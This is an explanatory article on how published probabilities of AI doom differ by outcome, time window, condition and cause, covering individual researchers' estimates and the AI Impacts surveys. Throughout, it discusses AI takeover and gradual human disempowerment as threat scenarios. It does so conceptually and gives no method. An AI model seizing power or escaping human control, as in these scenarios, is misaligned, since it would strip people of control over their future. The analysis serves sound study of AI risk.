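# How published probabilities of AI doom count outcomes that people survive

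## What can a probability of doom refer to?

P(doom) is the informal name for the probability that a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) leading to a disastrous outcome. The number depends on which outcome the person has in mind. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published three such probabilities in one post. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, 22% that AI systems take over, and 46% that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those same ten years. The probabilities differ because they are for different outcomes, and a newspaper could have reported any of them as his p(doom).

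The term p(doom) started as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, an online circle centred on the forum LessWrong. It reached the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. It has never had a fixed meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that the scenarios vary but generally include human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. One LessWrong user, commenting on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, complained that the term could mean AI takeover, human extinction or human extinction due to AI takeover, among other events. *Taboo p(doom)* points out that two people can hold the same p(doom) while one expects machines to strip humans for their atoms and the other expects a slow loss of influence in which nobody dies and everyone may live well. These two outcomes would plausibly take different measures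 to prevent.

### Deaths, lost potential and lost control

Extinction is the narrowest of these events. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the strict biological sense, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed several billion people would not qualify if anyone survived it. People live all over the world, and some of them depend little on modern infrastructure, so an argument for extinction needs a mechanism that would also reach those who survive the ruin of global institutions. Some forecasters also count a fall in population below a small number, such as 5,000, as extinction.

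A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills more than some number or share of people worldwide. The term has no settled definition, so forecasters who use it have to choose this casualty threshold. A common choice is 10% of humanity, which today is more than 800 million people. The term includes disasters from which the survivors could fully recover.

Existential catastrophe concerns the future that humanity loses and only indirectly the number of dead. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called a risk "existential" only if it was both global and terminal. In such a case, a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People can survive the second kind of outcome. Bostrom's examples of a terminal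 outcome for one person include death, but also permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence, which the victim survives without the prospect of the life they wanted. The loss must be permanent, so a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable in his scheme, since humanity could eventually recover from it.

The same paper divides existential risks into four groups. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into what Bostrom called posthumanity. A "shriek" is a posthuman future confined to a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable, and a "whimper" is a slow, irrevocable slide away from the things people value. Superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, appears in two of these groups. A badly programmed one might annihilate humankind, which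 is a bang, or take over and carry out its faulty goals, which Bostrom listed as a shriek. The AI scenario therefore included both lethal and survivable versions from the beginning.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised the scheme. An existential risk now threatened either premature extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", where "its" again refers to Earth-originating intelligent life. He replaced the four groups with four classes:

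- human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity (a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum attainable);
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches that level;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in a dismally and irremediably flawed way;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later ruins them.

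Only the first class requires extinction, although Bostrom remarked that most discussion up to then had dealt with that class alone.

Two details of Bostrom's 2013 paper complicate its use for AI. First, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species, so a future in which people had deliberately changed themselves into something else need not be a catastrophe. Read literally, this definition includes AI systems that kill everyone and go on to build their own civilisation, because they too are intelligent and originate on Earth. That outcome therefore seems to belong under flawed realisation rather than extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this problem by assuming that the end of the species also ends humanity's prospects, and they classify it as existential on that basis. They accept that anyone who lets successors inherit those prospects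 must revise the classification. Second, an existential catastrophe does not, by definition, have to be bad all things considered. Bostrom thought that most would probably be bad, but he left the verdict to theories of value.

In *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He expressly excludes new dark ages from which people could emerge. He later sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of world they lock in: one without humans (extinction), one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or one whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia).

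People often treat "existential" and "extinction" as synonyms. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that writers more often use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, and cites the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example. Reports of probability estimates sometimes make the same substitution. In 2020 the headline of AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* gave Ord's estimate as a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the same one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, an estimate that Ord did not make. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces a public list of p(doom) figures as probabilities of human extinction, but its footnote to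 the list uses the broader phrase "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

AI takeover and disempowerment both concern who holds power. In an AI takeover, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, whether or not people die. Disempowerment means that humans can no longer determine their collective future, though some or all of them stay alive. A takeover with survivors would cause this suddenly, but it could also happen without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*) locates the danger in the interaction of many societal systems, each of which moves away from human influence.

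Sienicki and Sienicki describe a route to permanent disempowerment in which people and institutions hand consequential decisions to automated systems because the systems appear more capable or more reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable on its own, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could challenge a decision or take it back. Delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people routinely delegate decisions and keep the means to reverse the delegation. The outcome becomes existential only when people lose those means permanently, and they might still be numerous and prosperous when that happens.

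The possibility of a quiet route changes the arithmetic. Put in words, the decomposition that Sienicki and Sienicki give is

P(existential outcome) = P(disaster) × P(existential outcome | disaster) + P(existential outcome without a disaster)

The vertical bar means "given", and the term that contains it is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. A forecaster who starts from disasters and asks how many of them would be final calculates only the product on the left. The last term covers gradual disempowerment, and leaving it out means assuming that gradual disempowerment has zero probability.

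### Six outcomes

These terms overlap, so a more detailed list of outcomes is easier to work with. The six outcomes below are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so one person's probabilities for them must add up to 100%.

- (A) AI systems take over and everyone dies.
- (B) AI systems take over and most people die, but some survive.
- (C) AI systems take over, few people die, and people keep living on Earth without power.
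- (D) No takeover happens, but an AI-related disaster kills 10% to 50% of people, and civilisation recovers.
- (E) No AI system seizes power, but humans lose control gradually or settle into a permanent dystopia.
- (F) None of these happens.

Each of the earlier terms picks out its own selection of letters.

| Term | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | yes | no, unless forecasters count a remnant of a few thousand | no | no | no |
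| Global catastrophe (10% of people die) | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Existential catastrophe | yes | if permanent | if permanent | no | if permanent |
| AI takeover | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Disempowerment | no, since nobody is left | yes | yes | no | yes |

People use "doom" for both extinction and disempowerment, although the two have no letter in common. Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe share A and sometimes B, but a forecaster who counts deaths includes D and leaves out C and E, while one who counts lost potential includes C and E and leaves out D. A survivable outcome, meaning a loss of control to AI after which a substantial human population remains alive, is typically C or the gradual part of E. Whether such an outcome should be called doom is partly a question of values, which can't be settled by assigning it a letter.

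F covers every outcome that the other categories leave out, so it includes some catastrophes as well as futures in which nothing goes wrong. If terrorists used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, the case would strictly fall under F because it would have involved no takeover. A takeover that killed a third of humanity would also fall under F, because it would fit neither B nor C.

D and the second form of E also depend on what happens afterwards, since D requires that civilisation recovers and E that a dystopia is permanent. A forecaster can count deaths up to 2100, but nobody can establish by then that a loss will last for ever. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a society's failure to recover from collapse by a particular date does not prove that it never will, and that a claim of permanence needs separate evidence about why the society could not recover later.

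### Time window, condition and cause

Even two people who both mean outcome A may publish numbers that aren't comparable. Isaac King lists some of the possible meanings in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a January 2024 essay that urges people to drop the term. P(doom) could be the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence.

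Lengthening the time window can raise the probability of a given event but never lower it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* described people who think that current language models will not lead to AGI but that real AGI, once it comes, will be hard to align with human aims. They may hold a high p(doom) for the years before 2100 and a low one for the years before 2030. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster from any source below 25%, and gave no end date. In 2013 he called 10% to 20% fairly typical of others' estimates of total existential risk this century. These figures need not conflict, because only the second is limited to this century. Christiano's ten-year windows are harder to compare with a forecast for 2100, because they open when powerful AI arrives and not on a calendar date. The comparison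 also requires a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

Adding a condition can change the number just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person gives a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century and a 50% chance of extinction if so. Leaving aside extinction by weaker AI, that person's overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A second person is certain that superintelligence is coming and gives a 20% chance that it would cause extinction, so their overall probability is also 20%. If an interviewer asks both for their probability of doom given superintelligence, they answer 50% and 20%, and the first person looks much more alarmed.

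A probability of doom also depends, less visibly, on what people will do about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned of extinction from AI for decades, objects that a useful probability of doom would be conditional on the actions taken. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he proposes that people instead exchange the minimum policies they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. His objection has merit because an overall estimate already includes a guess about how companies and governments will respond. Two researchers could agree on how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe and still publish very different numbers if only one of them trusts governments to step in.

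Finally, estimates differ in which causes they count. The narrowest include only misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from harmful human use, which may begin with a system that works exactly as designed, and from organisational failure and competitive deployment. Broader estimates may include terrorism or war with weapons that AI helped to develop. AI could also speed up technology in general, and something else could then kill people a few years later. Christiano thinks such deaths are a real possibility but would not describe them as coming "from AI". The broadest totals, such as Ord's one in six, also include asteroids and nuclear war. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about 10 of the 16.7 percentage points in Ord's total to AI.

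The choice of which causes to count affects some of the six outcomes more than others. A, B and C by definition involve AI systems acting against their developers' intentions, so a narrow reading does not change them. It does remove from D any disaster that people bring about with obedient AI, and from E any permanent dictatorship that a human ruler maintains with AI's help. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or criteria for the outcome cannot be combined directly. Anyone who averages p(doom) figures without first checking what each person meant is combining them directly.

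## What do the best-known individual estimates measure?

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance of that above 10% within the next decade. A year earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the two figures close together and describes "doom" as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Amodei's higher figure may not mean that he is more worried than Hubinger, because an outcome that everyone survived could count towards his 25% but not towards Hubinger's 10%.

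The table lists ten widely quoted estimates. Quotation marks show the speaker's own words, an asterisk marks anything from before 2025, and "not stated" means the speaker did not make the point clear in the quoted statement.

| Who | Probability | Event | Could people survive it? | Condition | Time window | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | "things go really, really badly" | yes | not stated | not stated | September 2025 |
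| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction (a journalist's paraphrase) | no | not stated | 30 years | 2024* |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | about 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | yes | none | not stated | July 2023* |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI kills "all humans" | no | not stated | 10 years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | not stated | not stated | someone creates superintelligence | not stated | October 2026 |
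| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 5–50% | "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves", with AI among the causes | depends on the definition | not stated | not stated | October 2026 |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy | 10–90% | "AI takeover" | yes | very powerful AI arrives soon | not stated | August 2022* |
| Max Tegmark, physicist | more than 90% | humans lose control of Earth | yes | a race to build AGI | not stated | April 2025 |
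| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9–99.999999% | humanity is wiped out (a journalist's paraphrase) | no | not stated | 100 years | 2024* |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | more than 95% | "everyone will die" | no | "If we go ahead on this" | not stated | wording from 2023*, number undated |

### Estimates of extinction

Hubinger's statement is the clearest of the ten, since it names both an event and a deadline. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces it in full, including his remark that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was giving a personal view, not a company forecast, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. His estimate therefore concerns systems he expects companies to build within the decade. However, "more than 10%" is a minimum,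 so he could believe the probability is 11% or 60%, and he did not say whether he was including cases in which people deliberately use AI to kill everyone.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check), joined the same exchange. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Those few words in brackets make the event much broader, because they include outcomes that people survive but that one considers similarly bad. Marks gave no percentage, but anyone estimating the probability of this broader event should give a number at least as high as for extinction alone.

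It is harder to tell what Hinton's 10–20% measures. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the Guardian's report, which puts the numbers in quotation marks but paraphrases the event as "human extinction within the next three decades". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* also reports the figure as a probability of extinction. In a June 2024 Q&A with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Hinton put his independent impression above 50% and his all-things-considered estimate at 10–20%. An independent impression is what someone would believe based on their own reasoning alone, while an all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to other people's opinions. Two people can therefore agree about the event, the deadline and the evidence but publish different numbers because only one has adjusted for other people's opinions.

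More recently, Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) reports this remark in *The problem with P(doom)* and agrees that nobody really knows how to make one.

TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* credits Yampolskiy with a 99.999999% chance of humanity being wiped out, while other reports give 99.9% within 100 years. The first figure leaves a one in 100 million chance of avoiding disaster and the second leaves one in 1,000, which is 100,000 times higher. Probably no one could have evidence precise enough to tell these figures apart, although the difference would hardly change what Yampolskiy recommends.

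Whether an estimate is conditional matters most in Yudkowsky's case. People usually quote his number as "more than 95%", with no date or qualification. But in *Time* in 2023 he wrote, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die", and the title of his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also conditional. If the number also assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, his overall probability of extinction from it is lower, unless he is certain that somebody will build it.

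### Estimates that leave room for survivors

Amodei has described the bad outcome differently each time. When an interviewer for Fortune (2023) asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he replied that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". On the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show*, he gave 10–25% for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". He said that this included failures of the model itself, misuse by people, organisations and states, and conflict that AI might provoke among them. He did not mention extinction in any of these statements, including the one from 2025, so readers cannot tell from them whether his highest figure rose because he became more worried or because he had a different event in mind.

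In the 2025 remark, Amodei also gave a 75% chance that things would go "really, really well". Together with the 25%, this leaves no probability for a mediocre future. He probably doesn't think such a future is impossible, and was speaking loosely in answer to a question he disliked. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he began with "I really hate that term".

Journalists then supplied the definition that Anthropic's CEO had not given. Axios explained p(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios's own post on X, which Windows Central reproduced, described the interviewer as asking for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the outcome as a "society-ending disaster". Many people could survive the end of their society, and a disaster need not end a society at all.

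Bengio, unusually, has explained part of how he reached his estimate. He told ABC News in 2023 that he put the chance of AI turning out "catastrophic" at about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI systems or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have rounded down or used other inputs that lowered the result. Because he included human attackers, he counted more causes than a researcher who asks only about misaligned AI. A later Fortune article quotes him applying "catastrophic" both to extinction and to "less radical events", such as the destruction of democracies.

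Irving's 50% assumes that someone creates superintelligence, while Bengio's 20% includes the chance that powerful AI does not arrive, so the gap alone doesn't show that Irving is far more pessimistic. Dividing Bengio's 20% by his 50% for human-level AI gives 40%, assuming that the catastrophe requires such AI and that both numbers cover the same decade. That would be fairly close to Irving's figure. But superintelligence is a stronger condition than human-level AI, and Irving's figure is usually quoted without a description of the event, which limits the comparison.

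Karnofsky's range of 10% to 90% covers the views he regarded as defensible, so its midpoint shouldn't be treated as his own probability. The range comes from a 2022 essay, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, which considers a "nearcast", a scenario in which AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. Those odds cover any AI takeover, whether or not people die.

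Tegmark's estimate of more than 90% is also about control. It is the chance that a race to build AGI ends with humans losing control of Earth. Extinction might follow much later, or never. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a post in which the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple separated the two outcomes. He thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away, but extinction ten to twenty. Someone with his views could give a high probability of losing control within five years and almost no probability of extinction in that time.

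In an October 2026 interview, Aaronson gave a range of 5–50% "depending on the definition of doom". He included scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role.

### What happens in a list

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table of almost 40 people with a single probability column. Its editors warn that the exact outcomes differ from one prediction to another, but they put some of the differences in footnotes, which readers can easily miss. The entry for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is more than 0%, based on his remark that the risk is "big enough to take seriously", which is not a probability. The table dates the 5–50% estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, but its reference is a LessWrong interview from May 2011. One of the most precise entries comes from the pseudonymous founder of the speech website 15.ai, who gave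 less than 1% for "humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI", which specifies the event, the deadline and the cause.

Some of these details disappear when others copy the list. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* presents it as estimates of human extinction "from losing control of ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which narrows both the outcome and the cause. The paper then reproduces six entries, and at least three do not fit that description:

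- Amodei appears with 10–25%, "including 'intentional misuse'". Someone who intentionally misuses an AI system has not lost control of it, and his words on the podcast concerned a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
- Hinton appears with 50%. According to the paper's own footnote, an interviewer had asked if he was optimistic that humanity could find a good way forward, and Hinton answered, "I'm kind of 50-50 on that." Failing to find a good way forward could mean extinction, but also many lesser disappointments.
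- Christiano appears with 50%, which is close to his 46% for any irreversible damage to humanity's future and more than twice his 20% for most humans dying.

The paper also rounds the estimate of Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner and a prominent sceptic, from less than 0.01% to 0%. The change is small, but 0% means the event is impossible rather than very unlikely.

The label "extinction doctrine" is partly defensible. The paper uses it for a school of thought, and concedes that some of the school's scenarios leave the human species alive. It justifies the name on the grounds that the school most commonly predicts extinction and that the other outcomes are "of similar magnitude and irrevocability". Grouping theories this way need not mislead anyone. But a probability that someone gave for one event does not carry over to another, even if both events are equally bad. Amodei also never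 said that his bad outcome would be irrevocable.

Newspapers make similar substitutions, and sometimes also attribute the estimate to the wrong person. *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, in the Canadian newspaper L'Express, explains p(doom) as the probability that AI exterminates humanity. It attributes a 10% chance within ten years to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation post Hubinger was answering. In the passage that Axios quoted, Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade but gave no percentage. The figure came from Hubinger, who had said "more than 10%".

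### Should people stop using the number?

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues against using the term, only partly because it is ambiguous. He says that explicit probabilities strike most people as odd, and that attaching one to an already strange claim makes both easier to dismiss. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while mostly keeping their probabilities to academic settings. King also objects to using the number to signal group membership. Some people quote a high p(doom) to show that they belong to the community worried about AI, and opponents use "doomer" to reject that community as a whole. He recommends naming a specific event when talking to people who understand probability, and using ordinary words such as "risky" with everyone else. The technology columnist Kevin Roose had described the term's social role in *Silicon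 Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric* (New York Times, December 2023). Asking for someone's p(doom) is partly a way of asking whether they have thought seriously about the danger.

A commenter on King's essay gives an example of how the ambiguity can hide what people disagree about. Alice and Bob both think that humans will very probably lose power to AI and that AI will probably not kill everyone. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob, who takes the term to mean extinction, says his is 5% and that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob considers disempowerment unlikely, but he puts it at 95% and thinks building AI is worth it anyway. Their disagreement is about values, and they could argue for hours about how AI systems behave without discovering this.

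A precise definition would solve that problem but would not answer the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026. It argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar past events, by deduction from a reliable model, or by subjective judgement. A car insurer can use records of past accidents by similar drivers, and astronomers can combine records with physics to estimate the risk from asteroids. Extinction by AI has no comparable record or theory, so the essay treats the published figures as intuitions that only look like measurements. It objects to governments basing policy on these figures, not to forecasting as research, because governments owe an explanation to the people their policies harm, such as companies that would suffer from a ban on openly released models.

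This is a strong argument against treating 10% as a measurement, but if nobody has a method that can justify 10%, nobody has one that can justify 0.01% either. A government that ignores the danger because the number is unfounded is acting as though it knew the risk was small.

Harford has a different worry, that even an accurate number may leave out what a decision-maker most needs to know. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to the form it would take. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still left them unprepared for laptops and games consoles. P(doom) has the same weakness if a government can learn from it that disaster is likely but not whether the disaster involves a pathogen, a coup by machines or a gradual transfer of authority.

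A probability is still more informative than a statement that someone takes AI risk seriously, which is no clearer about the event and doesn't show whether they mean a 1% or a 60% chance. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticises people for "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties" and doubts that the figures are close to reality. It nevertheless urges readers to treat them as experts across the field reporting an emergency, because a 5% chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting the field down. That argument holds only for the experts who meant killing everyone, who are fewer than half of the ten in the table.

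A p(doom) is most useful as a rough signal when people's numbers are very far apart. In a debate on the interview programme *Doom Debates*, Tegmark gave a p(doom) above 90% and Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, gave one below 0.1%. A gap that wide explains much of why two people want different laws. But the difference between 10% and 25% is well within the range that Aaronson covered by changing the definition. Even a very wide gap can mislead in a case like Alice and Bob's, because a person who was sure of an AI takeover and equally sure that people would survive it could honestly answer either 0.1% or 90%, depending on the definition. An interviewer could find out which definition the person is using by asking whether anyone is still alive in the outcome they have in mind.

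## What have surveys asked AI researchers?

Everyone who takes a survey answers the same question, which removes one source of confusion in lists of quoted p(doom) figures. The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. The results that newspapers have often reported as the field's estimate of human extinction all come from questions that combine extinction with outcomes people could survive.

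### From "extremely bad" to "extinction or disempowerment"

In 2016 AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely high-level machine intelligence was to have each of five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The survey defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported median probabilities of 20% for extremely good, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad, and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g human extinction)".

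Extinction is only an example in that last option. Respondents can infer from it roughly how bad an outcome has to be, but not which other outcomes are bad enough, so one researcher might include a permanent worldwide dictatorship and another might not. The 5% is also conditional on someone building HLMI, because the question was only about its effects.

AI Impacts kept this question in 2022 and added more direct ones. In the most general, respondents gave the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording no longer assumes HLMI, and it names two events instead of using an open-ended "e.g." Of the six outcomes listed earlier, an answer includes A (takeover and everyone dies) and may also include B (takeover with a minority of survivors), C (takeover with few deaths) and E (gradual loss of control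 or permanent dystopia). It also includes extinction without a takeover, which belongs under F, as in the earlier case of terrorists with an AI-designed pathogen.

How much of B, C and E a respondent includes depends on how they read the word "similarly". Disempowerment counts only if it is about as permanent and as severe as extinction. Someone who thinks a comfortable life under AI rule is far better than death would leave out most of C, while someone who thinks losing control of the future is nearly as bad as dying would include all of it. These two respondents could agree on what AI will do and still give different numbers, because the question requires a value judgement as well as a forecast.

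Nobody can split the answers afterwards into separate probabilities for extinction and survivable disempowerment. Suppose one researcher gives a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of survivable disempowerment, and another gives 1% and 9%. Both would answer 10%. A consistent respondent's probability of extinction can't be higher than their combined answer, so if the median answer is 5%, the median for extinction alone is 5% or less and could be close to zero.

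### Three versions of one question

In 2023 AI Impacts tested how much the wording mattered by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of the question (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). All three used the phrase about extinction or disempowerment but differed in the cause or the time window. Respondents also answered the older question about HLMI, shown in the last row.

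| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
| HLMI, assuming it exists, has an "extremely bad" long-run effect (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |

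The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

The second row should not be higher than the first. If people's inability to control advanced AI caused extinction, then AI advances caused it too, since there would otherwise have been no such systems to control. The general version also includes other causes, such as the terrorists with their pathogen. Anyone with consistent beliefs would therefore give the general version a probability at least as high, but the median for the control version was twice as high.

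Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same beliefs. Their means differ by 3.2 percentage points. This is about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone), based on the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey had far fewer respondents but showed the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

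A likely explanation is that "human inability to control" describes a route to disaster, while respondents who read "future AI advances" had to think of one themselves. Psychologists have found in many other settings that people judge a specific, vivid event to be more probable than a general one that contains it, and call this the conjunction fallacy. The mention of control may also have made respondents think more about disempowerment and less about death, but the merged answers can't show whether it did.

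The effect is smaller than it looks from the medians. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%. The mean for the control version was only about a fifth higher than for the general one. As expected, the 100-year version had the same median as the version without a deadline and a slightly lower mean.

There is a larger discrepancy between the direct questions and the "extremely bad" item. Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close, and suggest that respondents may have mostly taken "extremely bad" to mean extinction or comparable disempowerment. The means support this less. Extremely bad outcomes should include extinction and anything similarly severe, so they should be at least as probable, apart from disasters caused by AI less capable than HLMI. Yet the mean was 9% for extremely bad outcomes and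 16.2% for the general question.

The format probably accounts for much of this gap. The HLMI item asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes, four of which were not extremely bad, so raising one meant lowering another. The direct questions asked for a single probability. Answers in the two formats also moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

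Grace and colleagues also cite a much larger wording effect from a closely related study by Karger and colleagues (2023), which asked college graduates in different ways to estimate existential risks from AI. Graduates who first saw example odds of improbable events gave estimates that were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude. A full six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

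It isn't obvious whether people's answers are closer to what they believe with or without examples of other probabilities. Respondents who see no examples may write 5% because it is the smallest number that feels natural, while examples of very rare events may suggest that the right answer is also tiny. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect. They also say that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, which suggests that more examples would not lower their answers radically. That is weak evidence, because people who already believe the danger is large have more reason to think about it. An experiment that gave example odds to a random half of the researchers would test the effect of examples more directly.

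### The latest survey

The fourth AI Impacts survey went out in December 2024, and its results appeared in September 2026. The general question was again about the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, the mean among 1,489 respondents was 18.2%. About 51% of these respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

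The median on the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but researchers' views changed much less. The mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. If only 51% of respondents across the three versions gave 10% or more, the combined median only just reaches 10%, and a few lower answers would have brought it below that. The 2023 means average 16.6% when weighted by the number of people who answered each version, compared with 18.2% in the new survey. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but it would be misleading to say that their p(doom) had doubled.

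A median also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median answer in December 2024 was 10%, but about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and about a quarter at 25% or more. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in the 2023 data ran from 0% to 70%. With a merged question, some of that spread may come from respondents counting different kinds of disempowerment.

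Kauk then asked 241 language models the 2023 general question, word for word. Their median was also 10%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement does not independently support the researchers' latest median. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they plausibly repeat an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained them.

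The researchers who answered in December 2024 had not seen the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds respondents through publications and those companies now publish less.

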